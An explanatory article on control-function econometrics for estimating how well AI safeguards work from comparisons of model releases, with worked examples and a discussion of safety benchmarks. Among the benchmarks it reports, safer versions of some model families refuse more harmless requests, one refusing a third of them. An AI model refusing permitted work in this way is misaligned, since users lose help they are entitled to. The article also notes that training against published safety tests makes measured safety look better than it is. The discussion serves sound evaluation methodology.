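# Control-function correction for developers' choices when comparing the safety of AI model releases

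## Why a safer-looking release does not show which safety measures work

The control-function approach is an econometric method for estimating the effect of a choice when the person who made it knew something the analyst does not. The analyst estimates the part of the choice that observed causes don't explain, then adds it to a regression as a stand-in for the missing knowledge. Economists developed the approach for problems such as estimating the effect of job training, which people enter for their own reasons. AI developers present a similar problem because they test a model before releasing it, and what they learn affects how much safety training and filtering they apply. An outsider comparing the released models sees the test scores and perhaps the safeguards, but not the private findings that prompted those safeguards.

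A *release* is a model version that a developer makes available to users, together with its safeguards. The *safety outcome*, Y, is a measured result for a release, usually a *violation rate*, which is the share of test cases in which the model does something the test counts as harmful. The *safeguard choice*, D, is a training or deployment measure that the developer selects. An analyst can record D as an amount or as a yes or no.

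### The question is a causal one

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot, giving each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Violation rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Newer models tended to have lower rates.

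A hospital choosing among these models can use the figures directly, since it only needs to know which model has the lowest violation rate. But the figures don't show why the safer models are safer. The proprietary and open-weight models come largely from different companies (Google has models in both groups), and they can differ in size, training data and budget as well as in safeguards. The 49-point gap between the medians combines the effects of all these differences. The narrower causal question is how a given release's violation rate would differ if its developer had chosen a different safeguard level for the same underlying model.

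Nakao and Takemoto do answer one small question of that kind. They took the 17 models with violation rates above 80% and ran them again with a reminder to behave responsibly added to the prompts. The mean rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. The same 17 models stand on both sides of the comparison, so differences between models cannot explain the drop. (It is still an answer about the least safe models only. The Claude models, which averaged 13.5% without any reminder, might gain less or nothing.)

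Outsiders can add a sentence to a prompt, but they can rarely run this kind of test on the safeguards that matter most, because only the developer can retrain a proprietary model with half the safety training. Developers could help by publishing results from both before and after they apply their safeguards. Most report only one or the other, according to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

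*The Granularity Gap* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in two generations of Google's Gemini models. In the older generation, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model (1.94 against 1.71, where higher is worse). In the newer one, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash (1.46 against 1.53). The paper names a change in training method that might explain part of this reversal, but it "cannot confirm specific training methodology changes". The comparison therefore doesn't show whether that change contributed to the reversal.

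*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the causal question formally. A model's training recipe is all the controllable parts of its training. Any change to the recipe has two *potential outcomes*, the result with the change and the result without it, and the effect of the change is the expected difference between them. The ideal experiment would train many models both ways and compare the averages, but this costs far too much at the scale of leading models. One substitute is to look for patterns in data on existing models, as any comparison of releases does. König and colleagues judge that the main threat to such work is to its *internal validity*, meaning whether the pattern reflects a genuine effect.

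### What ordinary regression measures

Analysts usually look for these patterns with regression. In its simplest form, regression fits a straight line through the data, and the *slope* of the line is the average difference in Y that goes with one more unit of D. An analyst can also include *covariates*, written X, which are observed features such as model size or release date. The regression then compares releases as if those features were equal. Nakao and Takemoto did this for 45 open-weight models. With release date held fixed, a model one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) had a violation rate about 10 percentage points lower.

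To see what can go wrong, leave the covariates out for a moment and suppose that violation rates arise like this:

Y = a + bD + U

Here a is a constant, and b is the causal effect of one more unit of safeguard on the violation rate. U is every other cause of the violation rate that the analyst does not observe. The important part of U is *hidden risk*, a tendency of the model to behave unsafely that the developer may know about.

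The regression slope is a different object from b. It equals the covariance of D and Y (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of D (how much D moves on its own). Put the equation for Y into that ratio and it splits in two:

slope = Cov(D,Y) / Var(D) = b + Cov(D,U) / Var(D)

The second term is the bias. It is zero only when the safeguard choice, D, is uncorrelated with the unobserved causes, and a developer who responds to hidden risk makes them correlated. Econometricians then call D an *endogenous regressor*. As Stringham (2025) writes in *Control-function models in Stata*, "when x moves in our data, so does u", where x is the regressor and u the unobserved causes. When the correlation comes from a common cause, as it does when hidden risk drives both the safeguards and the violations, it is called *confounding*.

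A larger sample makes the estimate of the slope more precise but does not reduce the bias, so the slope still differs from the safety measure's true effect.

The sign of the bias depends on how developers behave. A safeguard that works has a negative b, because it lowers violations. If developers put more safeguards on the models they privately know to be riskier, Cov(D,U) is positive, the bias pushes the slope up towards zero, and the safeguard looks weaker than it is. If developers respond to risk strongly enough, the slope turns positive and a useful safeguard appears to cause harm, just as a medicine can look harmful because the people who take it are sicker than those who don't. If instead cautious companies both build less risky models and add more safeguards, the covariance is negative, and the regression attributes to the safeguards some of the safety that came from building less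 risky models. Both patterns seem plausible, and they could hold at different companies, in which case a pooled regression mixes two opposite errors in unknown proportions.

The closest precedent in AI research concerns capability. Researchers have tried to use records of past models to estimate algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power or data needed for a given level of performance. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories decide how much computing power to use after seeing how good their own algorithms are. The resulting error could go in either direction here too, because laboratories with the best algorithms may also have the largest datasets, or may not bother with large datasets because they are already ahead.

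Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates of real models, with true progress set at 45% a year. The standard regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when hidden algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5 with log dataset size, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much hidden quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume, but errors this large in both directions are reason enough not to rely on a guess about the direction of the bias.

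### Four constructed releases

An invented example illustrates the bias. Four kinds of release are equally common. D is the amount of safeguard in arbitrary units, and Y is the violation rate in percent. Z is an outside circumstance, unrelated to how risky the models were, that led some developers to use less safeguarding (−1) and others to use more (1). V is the part of the developer's choice that Z does not explain. In this example, V exactly tracks hidden risk, which the analyst cannot see.

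| Release | Z | V (hidden) | D | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 45 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 43 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 37 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 35 |

Two rules generate the table. Developers choose D = 5 + Z + V, so they add safeguards when they know a model is risky. The violation rate is Y = 60 − 4D + 3V, so each unit of safeguards lowers it by 4 percentage points, and hidden risk, V, raises or lowers it by 3.

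An analyst who has only D and Y runs an ordinary regression of Y on D. The average of D is 5 and the average of Y is 40. Releases 2 and 3 are at the average of D, so they add nothing to the covariance, which is (−2 × 5 + 2 × −5) / 4 = −5. The variance of D is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2. The estimated slope is therefore −5/2 = −2.5, while the true effect is −4.

The formula accounts for the missing 1.5, because U is 3V in this example, which makes Cov(D,U) equal to 3, and 3 divided by 2 is 1.5. A regulator who relied on the regression would expect two more units of safeguard to cut violations by 5 points, but they would cut them by 8. The safeguard could therefore fail a cost-benefit test that it should pass. Release 4 has the lowest violation rate of the four, but without its safeguards it would be one of the two riskier models.

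Adding Z, the only other recorded variable, to the regression as an ordinary covariate makes the estimate worse. The regression then compares release 1 with release 2, and release 3 with release 4. Within each pair, the release with two more units of safeguard has a violation rate only 2 points lower, so the slope is −1. Holding Z fixed removes the only variation in D that was unrelated to hidden risk. A control function uses Z differently and recovers the −4.

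### Exchangeability, and why the data cannot test it

The plain comparison would be valid under *exchangeability*, which means that the releases being compared would have had the same outcomes, on average, under the same choice. König and colleagues express this as independence between a release's potential outcome under any given treatment and the treatment it actually received.

The four releases would have different violation rates even with the same amount of safeguard. With 5 units each, Releases 1 to 4 would have rates of 37%, 43%, 37% and 43%. Release 4, whose developer chose 7 units, would therefore have a higher rate than Release 1, whose developer chose 3.

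Only someone who knows the rules behind the table can make that calculation. The analyst never sees release 4 with 5 units, which is why König and colleagues call exchangeability untestable from observational data alone. A rival account, in which the true effect is −2.5 and Y = 52.5 − 2.5D + W, reproduces every violation rate in the table exactly if W, the unobserved causes, equals 0, 3, −3 and 0 for the four releases. Under this account, W averages zero at each level of D, so the ordinary regression is unbiased. The analyst cannot tell the true account from the rival using the columns for D and Y, even with a thousand more releases of the same four kinds.

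The two accounts differ in how Z relates to the unobserved causes. In the true account, the unobserved causes average zero for both values of Z, while in the rival they average 1.5 when Z is −1 and −1.5 when Z is 1. An analyst with good reason to think that Z has no link to the unobserved causes can therefore reject the rival. But that reason has to come from knowing what Z is and how it came about, because the table fits both accounts equally well.

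Covariates can help when they capture the common cause. König and colleagues discuss calendar time as an example. Newer models need less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures may partly explain this, but over the same years developers have also tuned their training data towards the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. An analyst would need to observe the training data to separate the two effects, and companies often keep that data secret.

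The standard covariates can miss much of what distinguishes one model from another. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) regressed the benchmark scores of 809 models on training compute, release period and developer, which together explained only about half of the variation. Large differences remained among models from the same developer. At the major companies, models at the 90th percentile of the unexplained variation turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. These are capability scores, and unexplained variation biases a slope only if it is correlated with the choice under study. Still, compute, date and developer are unlikely to capture everything a developer knows about a model's safety.

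Exchangeability can also fail because of how releases enter the data. König and colleagues cite evidence that some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score, so a high score is partly a sign that the company had the resources to test many variants.

### Where control functions come from

The control-function approach grew out of a problem of missing data. A wage study, for example, has wages only for people who work, and they may differ from people who don't in ways no survey records. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the resulting bias as the effect of leaving a variable out of a regression. In the wage study, that variable is the average of the unobserved causes of wages among the people in the sample. Heckman showed how to estimate it from an equation that predicts who gets into the sample, and then include it in the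 wage regression. He applied the method to women's labour supply. Heckman and Robb (1985), in *Alternative Methods For Evaluating the Impact of Interventions*, studied how to measure a training programme's effect on earnings when people choose whether to take part, which is much closer to a developer choosing safeguards. By the time of Wooldridge (2015), in *Control Function Methods in Applied Econometrics*, the approach had become a general one for endogenous regressors in linear and nonlinear models.

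Using control-function correction to study the safety of AI releases is still a proposal, and no published study appears to have tried it. In related work, Whitfill suggests looking for something that shifts laboratories' computing budgets without affecting the quality of their algorithms. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses local wage levels in a similar way to study how AI companies trade off researchers against computing power. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) deals with hidden causes behind the choice of a model, but it studies choices by users rather than developers. It identifies the answer from an experiment and simulated outputs, then uses the much larger usage logs only to make the estimate more precise.

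*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) is the closest attempt at a Heckman-type correction. It applies the correction to public tables of benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report. Howe had no counterpart to Z, a variable that affects whether a score appears without affecting the score itself. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation between the hidden causes of reporting and the hidden causes of performance reached its limit of plus or minus one, which often happens when the data are not informative enough to estimate the correction. Howe presents the work as a caution about method and does not derive corrected scores from it.

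## How developers choose safeguards and what published comparisons leave out

Why developers choose a safeguard determines whether a plain comparison of releases makes it look too weak or too strong. Some developers tighten their safeguards after a worrying test, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. Three other patterns usually make safeguards look stronger than they are. Some developers have more money or a more cautious culture than their rivals and take many precautions at once, most of which nobody records. Industry practices and the models themselves both change over time. And developers sometimes train against the kinds of test that outsiders later use to compare them.

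### Safeguards added after worrying tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has documented one such decision in detail. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. The main addition was a group of classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's responses and block a narrow class of dangerous content.

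*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decision to apply these protections to Claude Opus 4 to two findings. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some outside testers also reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed the protections, though it had not concluded that the model did need them. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved more modestly and did not approach the thresholds of concern.

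Test results were only part of the reason for the stronger protections. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put them on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet shown that the model needed them, because it wanted to be ready early and get some practice. An analyst could partly predict this decision from the public trend in capabilities, but the outside testers' impression of Opus 4 is much harder to include in a regression.

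Suppose an analyst compares how much different releases help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The model's knowledge, which led Anthropic to add the classifiers, would also let it give more help without them. D and U then rise together, so the classifiers look weaker than they are. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if further testing cleared the model. That would strengthen the correlation, because the models that kept the protections would be the ones Anthropic still worried about.

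How much of an estimated safeguard effect is bias depends on the outcome the analyst picks. The classifiers in Anthropic's ASL-3 protections initially covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic did not design the new deployment measures to address unrelated problems. The protections should therefore barely change a model's violation rate when it acts as a hospital robot. If an analyst regressed those rates on whether a release had ASL-3 protections, the true effect would be about zero and nearly all of the estimated slope would be bias.

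Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but it still ties safeguards to risk by pairing them with capability thresholds. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version in early December. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, it promises to extend those protections to more uses.

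But an outsider could not reproduce these decisions from published scores. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The more a safeguard decision depends on private judgement, the more of it belongs to V, the part of the choice that recorded variables do not explain.

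Competitors can also affect a developer's choice of safeguards. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it commits to delaying development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Its commitment to that standard depends on what its rivals do, so two equally risky models could get different safeguards because of another company's progress.

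### Precautions that come together

Anthropic used classifiers for Opus 4, but it also monitored conversations after the fact, paid outsiders to report weaknesses, watched public forums for new ways around its protections, and prepared to retrain the classifiers quickly when someone found one. An analyst who records only whether a release had a classifier will attribute the effect of all these measures to the classifier.

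Comparisons are also biased when companies differ in wealth or caution. A careful company may filter its training data, employ more safety staff and test for longer, and it will probably score high on any single safeguard an analyst records. All these practices lower its models' violation rates, so the recorded safeguard looks more effective than it is.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the potential for misuse depends on "what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them". Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he is not a neutral judge of which developers are careful. A developer that tests more thoroughly finds more risks, and may therefore add more safeguards than a careless rival whose model is just as risky. So even if a high D is a sign of danger within each company, differences in D between companies can reflect care more than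 danger.

Nakao and Takemoto's results are consistent with broad differences between companies, but cannot prove them. Claude models had low violation rates in all nine categories of harmful instruction. A general habit of careful training might produce that pattern, but a filter aimed at one hazard would not. Company culture cannot explain all the differences between models, though, because Google makes both the proprietary Gemini models, whose violation rates averaged 28.0%, and the open-weight Gemma models, whose rates averaged 64.4%.

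### Changes over time and training for the test

Newer models in the hospital study tended to be safer. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61 across all 72 models, −0.40 among proprietary models and −0.46 among open-weight ones. A value of −1 would mean that every newer model had a lower violation rate than every older one. If developers gradually adopted a particular safeguard over the same period, a regression that didn't control for release date would overstate the safeguard's effect, because the estimate would include the effects of everything else that improved, such as unrelated changes in training methods.

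Growing capability can have the opposite effect. A model that knows more biology can do more damage when its safeguards fail, so the unobserved causes of outcomes like help with weapons may be getting worse over time even as practices improve. The direction of the bias is then unclear without more information.

Training aimed at the tests creates a different kind of error. Write the measured violation rate as R + M, where R is the rate in ordinary use and M is the gap between the test and ordinary use. Training on material that resembles the test makes M negative, because the model does better on the test than it does elsewhere. If the developers with the most safeguards also do the most of this training, the slope picks up an extra term:

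slope for measured rate = slope for R + Cov(D,M) / Var(D)

The extra term is negative, so the safeguard looks better than it would in ordinary use. This can happen even when the developer doesn't intend to cheat. When somebody finds a way around Anthropic's classifiers, the company can generate many similar attacks and train on them. The company found that this substantially reduces the success of attacks like the known ones, and reduces the success of unfamiliar ones by less. A test made up of familiar attacks would therefore exaggerate the improvement in protection.

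Publishing a test makes it more likely that developers will train later models on it. Nakao and Takemoto released all 270 of their harmful instructions and asked people to use them only for safety evaluation and defence research. Developers could still train on them, deliberately or because the instructions turn up in text collected from the web. A second comparison with the same instructions would therefore be harder to interpret than the first.

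### Seventy-two models in a simulated hospital

Nakao and Takemoto's comparison of 72 models is informative even though it doesn't record any safeguards. They used OpenAI models to write 30 harmful instructions in each of the nine categories, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each response violated at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The average violation rate was 54.4%, and 37 of the models violated the principles in more than half of the cases.

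Average violation rates by model family were 13.5% for Claude, 28.0% for Gemini, 36.9% for GPT, 63.4% for Qwen, 64.4% for Gemma and 80.7% for Llama. The GPT average includes the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 93.3%. In most families, instructions to delay an emergency response or tamper with a medical device produced more violations than instructions to steal supplies or damage the hospital. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the first kind can look like legitimate clinical commands. A different mix of harm categories would have changed the overall rates, and perhaps the order of some models.

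The 49-point gap between the proprietary and open-weight medians also does not separate the effects of training from those of filtering. Nakao and Takemoto reached the proprietary models through their companies' online interfaces, so any filter a company runs there would count in its model's favour. They ran the open-weight models on their own machines, with no added safeguards. The comparison is still reasonable for someone choosing a product, since a release includes its safeguards.

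They also checked whether the safer models were simply refusing everything, by rewriting each harmful instruction as a harmless one. Across all 72 models, violations on harmful instructions did not correlate significantly with refusals of harmless ones. Within families, however, the versions with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless requests. Each family had only seven models, but these results suggest that some of the improvement within a family came from a general increase in caution, which the pooled comparison does not show.

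To separate the effects of size and date, Nakao and Takemoto fitted a *mixed model* to 45 open-weight models in four families. It is a regression in which each family can also sit somewhat above or below the common line:

violation rate = a + β₁ × size + β₂ × release date + family shift + error

The coefficients were −0.105 for size (95% confidence interval −0.154 to −0.055) and −0.130 for release date (−0.176 to −0.085). Nakao and Takemoto call these standardized coefficients, but they standardized only the two predictors and left the violation rate in its original units. A model one standard deviation newer therefore had a violation rate about 13 percentage points lower at the same size, slightly more than the difference for size. A second analysis, of all 12,150 individual responses from these models, found effects in the same directions.

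The estimated variance of the family shifts was zero. Nakao and Takemoto think this suggests that differences between families come largely from size and recency rather than from how each family was trained, but they warn that four families are too few to be sure.

That reading seems too strong, even with the warning. The regression excludes Claude, GPT and Gemini because their developers don't publish model sizes, and heavy investment in safeguards would be most likely to show up in these families. Release date and family also overlap. Every Llama model in the study derives from the Llama 3, 3.1 or 3.2 series, which Meta first released in 2024. High violation rates among them could be due to their age or to Meta's choices, and a regression with so few families has little basis for telling these apart.

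With the variance at zero, the family term also does no work. Every family shift becomes zero and the equation turns back into an ordinary regression on size and date. Whatever confounding there was between families is still in the coefficients. (The families also appear to follow the base model, so a Llama model that some other group retrained for medical use still counts as Llama. A family in this sense is not a developer.)

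Even after adjusting for size and date, the typical open-weight model was about 15 percentage points away from its predicted rate (the square root of the residual variance, 0.022). Differences in safeguards and in hidden risk could each explain some of the remaining variation.

### Eight releases and two panels of raters

A comparison of successive models from the same company avoids some of these problems. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested two generations of models from each of four developers with the same 726 prompts. Professional testers wrote the prompts to draw out help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and the other half paired the same request with an image. People rated each response from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", producing 82,256 ratings.

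Ford and colleagues compared the AI models mainly by fitting a statistical model to these ratings. They also computed the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that drew out harmful content. It rose by 8 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by 10 from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell by 7 points for Mistral's Pixtral models and by 5 for Alibaba's Qwen models.

The paper gives two conflicting sets of attack success rates for the older models, and the main-text rates for GPT-4o are probably wrong. For text-only prompts, the main text lists 4.3% for GPT-4o and 26.2% for GPT-5, a rise of about 22 points, yet Ford and colleagues describe the change as a 4% decrease. The appendix rates fit the changes they report, which are down 4 points for text, up 18 with images and up 8 overall. In the appendix, GPT-4o's rate is 30% for text and 9% for prompts with images, against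 26% and 27% for GPT-5. About 19% of GPT-4o's individual ratings were above "not at all harmful", which also matches its overall rate in the appendix.

The counts can also be used to assess how serious the harm was. In the table below, the attack success rates come from the appendix, and the last two columns are calculated from the counts of ratings.

| Older and newer release | Attack success | Ratings of moderate harm or worse | Ratings marked as flat refusals |
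|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19%, 27% | 15%, 13% | 63%, 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 9%, 19% | 6%, 8% | 13%, 1% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62%, 55% | 53%, 43% | 2%, 1% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39%, 34% | 31%, 27% | 31%, 40% |

GPT-5 looks less safe than GPT-4o on attack success, but slightly safer if only moderate or worse harm counts. The whole increase in attack success came from responses that raters called mildly harmful, which rose from 4% to 14% of the total. "Extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Whether GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o therefore depends on how much mildly harmful responses matter.

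The raters changed as well. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, and the refusal analysis in the appendix lists 29 participants, so it seems nobody did both. If the second group was more inclined to call something mildly harmful, every newer model would look worse for that reason alone. This can't be the full explanation, because Qwen's share of mild ratings went down. But it is a small example of changes that coincide over time, since the new models came with new raters and Ford and colleagues' statistical model cannot fully separate the two effects.

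Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm scores to high refusal rates, but their own counts don't fit this well. Flat refusals made up only 13% of ratings for Sonnet 3.5 and about 1% for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 63% for GPT-4o. Claude may have declined in other ways, since the label covered generic refusals and not every harmless answer.

Flat refusals nearly disappeared in GPT-5, which is the most visible change of practice in the data. This change may be connected to the rise in mildly harmful answers, but OpenAI changed the underlying model at the same time, and Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see the training or filtering behind any of the eight releases. The 82,256 ratings cover only eight releases, so they provide only eight observations for estimating what a safeguard does.

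### What the usual controls remove

An analyst who had recorded the safeguards could try to go further with *developer fixed effects*. These give each developer its own constant in the regression, which amounts to subtracting each developer's averages from its releases:

Y − developer's average Y = b(D − developer's average D) + (U − developer's average U)

Fixed effects remove anything that is the same for all of a developer's releases, such as a stable culture of caution. Unlike the family shifts in the mixed model, they do not require these constants to be unrelated to the other variables. They do not adjust for differences between releases, including the private findings that made the developer choose more protection for one of them.

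An invented example shows the danger. Each unit of safeguard (D) again lowers the violation rate by 4 percentage points, and V is again the part of the choice that responds to hidden risk. Developer A is cautious. It averages 7 units and takes unrecorded precautions that lower its violation rates by another 10 points. Developer B averages 3 units and takes no other precautions. Each developer uses one unit more than its average for a risky model and one unit less for a safer one. The violation rate is 60 − 4D + 3V, minus 10 for developer A.

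| Release | V (hidden) | D | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −1 | 6 | 23 |
| A2 | 1 | 8 | 21 |
| B1 | −1 | 2 | 49 |
| B2 | 1 | 4 | 47 |

An ordinary regression on all four releases gives a slope of −5.4, which is too steep because it includes the benefit of A's other precautions. With fixed effects, the regression compares A1 with A2 and B1 with B2. In each pair, the release with two more units of safeguard has a rate only 2 points lower, so the slope is −1. Fixed effects remove the bias from company culture, but the estimate's error grows from 1.4 to 3 because the two biases had partly cancelled each other.

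Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the same generation and activated stronger protections for Opus 4, which had the more worrying results. Comparing the two models controls for the company's culture but not for hidden differences in their risk.

Using fixed effects also means assuming that a developer stays the same over time. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that approach with its current one, which separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. An analysis with a single constant for Anthropic would miss any effect of this change on how it chooses safeguards.

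A control for release date removes changes that happened at a steady pace for all developers, but not sudden changes or changes particular to one company. If most developers adopted a safeguard over the same two years, most of the variation in D is over time, so the control removes much of the evidence about the safeguard along with the confounding. Nakao and Takemoto's 13 points for release date may well include the effect of better safeguards, but the size of that effect is unknown.

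A model's release date can itself result from the developer's decision about safeguards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A model held back for more safeguards gets a later release date. A regression that controls for release date then compares it with models that other developers finished more recently, which may be better for unrelated reasons.

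Capability is the most obvious variable to control for, since it prompted the ASL-3 decision. Controlling for it works if the analyst measures it before the developer adds the safeguard, but most available scores describe the finished release, and some safeguards change those scores. Removing dangerous biology from the training data, for instance, works by making the model less capable in that area.

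The size of the resulting error follows from a little algebra. Let C₀ be capability without the safeguard, and let each unit of safeguard reduce it by k, so that the analyst observes C = C₀ − kD. Suppose that violations depend on the safeguard and on the original capability:

Y = a + bD + gC₀

Replacing C₀ with C + kD gives

Y = a + (b + gk)D + gC

A regression that controls for the observed score C estimates b + gk instead of b. If b is −4, k is 2 and g is 0.5, the estimate is −3, which understates the safeguard's effect by a quarter. If two releases have equal scores after safeguarding, the one with more safeguards must have been more capable before they were added, and here g is positive, so more capable models are more dangerous. If more capable models are instead better at recognising harmful requests, g is negative and the regression overstates the safeguard's effect.

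Parameter count, which Nakao and Takemoto's regression uses to measure size, mostly avoids this problem because safety training and filters don't usually change it. But it is a rough measure of capability, and proprietary developers keep it secret. Test scores from before the safeguards were added would be better, and developers often have them, though few publish results from both before and after. Even those scores wouldn't reflect some of what Anthropic knew about Opus 4, including outside testers' impression that the model was unlike anything they had seen.

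## The control function with a measurable safeguard and a linear effect

Fixed effects and ordinary covariates don't remove V from the comparison because no recorded variable captures it. A control function estimates V from the developer's choice. In the simplest case, the safeguard is a quantity, such as hours of safety training, and each extra unit changes the violation rate by the same number of points in every release. The analyst also needs an *instrument*, Z, which shifts the safeguard choice but has no other connection to the violation rate. Good instruments for AI releases are hard to find, but we assume for now that one exists.

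### The derivation

Imbens and Wooldridge (2007), in *Control Function and Related Methods*, derive the method in a few lines. In the notation used here, it starts from one equation for the outcome and one for the choice:

Y = a + bD + cX + U

D = h + pZ + qX + V

The equation for D is the *first stage*. V is the residual from regressing D on Z and X, so it is uncorrelated with both by construction. The analyst assumes that U is also uncorrelated with Z and X, so any correlation between D and U must come through V.

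The next step splits U into a part that moves with V and a part that doesn't:

U = rV + e, where r = Cov(V,U) / Var(V)

Nobody can run this regression, since neither U nor V is observed, but r and e are still well defined. Choosing r this way makes e uncorrelated with V. Substituting for U in the outcome equation gives

Y = a + bD + cX + rV + e

D is no longer endogenous in this equation. To see why, replace D with its first-stage equation and take the covariance with e:

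Cov(D,e) = p Cov(Z,e) + q Cov(X,e) + Cov(V,e) = 0

The last term is zero because of how r was chosen. The other two are zero because e is U minus a multiple of V, and both U and V are uncorrelated with Z and X. An ordinary regression of Y on D, X and V would therefore estimate b correctly in a large sample.

The analyst doesn't have V, but can estimate it. In practice the method takes two regressions:

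1. Regress D on X and Z, and save the *first-stage residual*, which is the actual D minus the predicted D.
2. Regress Y on D, X and that residual. The coefficient on D is the estimate of b.

The residual is the control function. (The standard errors that ordinary software prints for the second regression need adjusting, because the software treats the residual as known when it is only an estimate.)

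A positive residual means that the developer used more safeguards than the observed circumstances predict. The reason could be a worrying private finding, a generous safety budget, or a cautious manager, so the residual does not measure hidden risk. The residual's coefficient, r, has the same sign as the bias in ordinary regression, and the correction works whether that bias is positive or negative.

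The second regression must exclude Z. D is exactly the sum of the residual and a prediction made from Z and X, so if Z were included, the regression could not separate the coefficients. An analyst therefore can't test for a direct effect of Z on violations by adding Z to this regression.

### The four releases corrected

In the invented example from the first section, the true effect is −4 points per unit of safeguard, but ordinary regression gives −2.5. There are no covariates, so the first stage regresses D on Z alone. D averages 4 when Z is −1 and 6 when Z is 1, and these averages are its predictions.

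| Release | Z | D | Predicted D | Residual | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 45 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 43 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 37 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 35 |

We can find the coefficients in the second regression by comparing pairs of releases. Releases 1 and 3 have the same residual, but release 3 has two more units of safeguard and a violation rate 8 points lower. Releases 2 and 4 also share a residual and differ by the same amounts, so the coefficient on D is −8/2 = −4. Releases 2 and 3 have equal safeguards, but their residuals differ by 2 and their violation rates by 6 points, so the coefficient on the residual is 3. Both coefficients match the rule that generated the table, Y = 60 − 4D + 3V.

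Adding the residual compares releases whose developers departed from the prediction by the same amount, so the remaining differences in safeguards come from Z. Adding Z as an ordinary covariate does the reverse.

### Why two-stage least squares agrees

*Two-stage least squares* is the standard way to use an instrument. It has the same first stage as the control function, but its second regression uses predicted D instead of actual D and leaves out the residual. In the example, Y averages 44 when predicted D is 4, and 36 when it is 6. Y falls by 8 as predicted D rises by 2, so the estimated effect is again −4 per unit of D.

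The two methods agree on any dataset when the outcome equation is linear in D and the first stage is an ordinary linear regression that includes all the covariates. Stringham gives a short proof. Write D as its prediction plus its residual and collect terms:

Y = a + b(predicted D) + cX + (b + r)(residual) + e

Least squares makes the residual exactly uncorrelated with the prediction and with X. Dropping the residual from the regression therefore leaves the coefficient on predicted D unchanged and gives two-stage least squares.

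This equation also explains the earlier wrong answers. The coefficient on the residual is b + r = −4 + 3 = −1, which is what the analyst got by holding Z fixed. Ordinary regression gives a single slope to both parts of D, so it averages −4 and −1, weighted by how much each part varies. The two parts vary equally here, so the average is −2.5.

The two methods agree algebraically even when a bad instrument makes both estimates wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that the instrument is good.

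### The assumptions

**Relevance.** The instrument must shift the safeguard choice when the covariates are held fixed, so p ≠ 0 in the first stage. The analyst can check this from the first-stage estimate of p, but a study that passes the check may still have too little power to detect an effect. In a simulation in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a design with 3,000 observations and a first stage that met the usual standard had only a 6% chance of detecting a small true effect.

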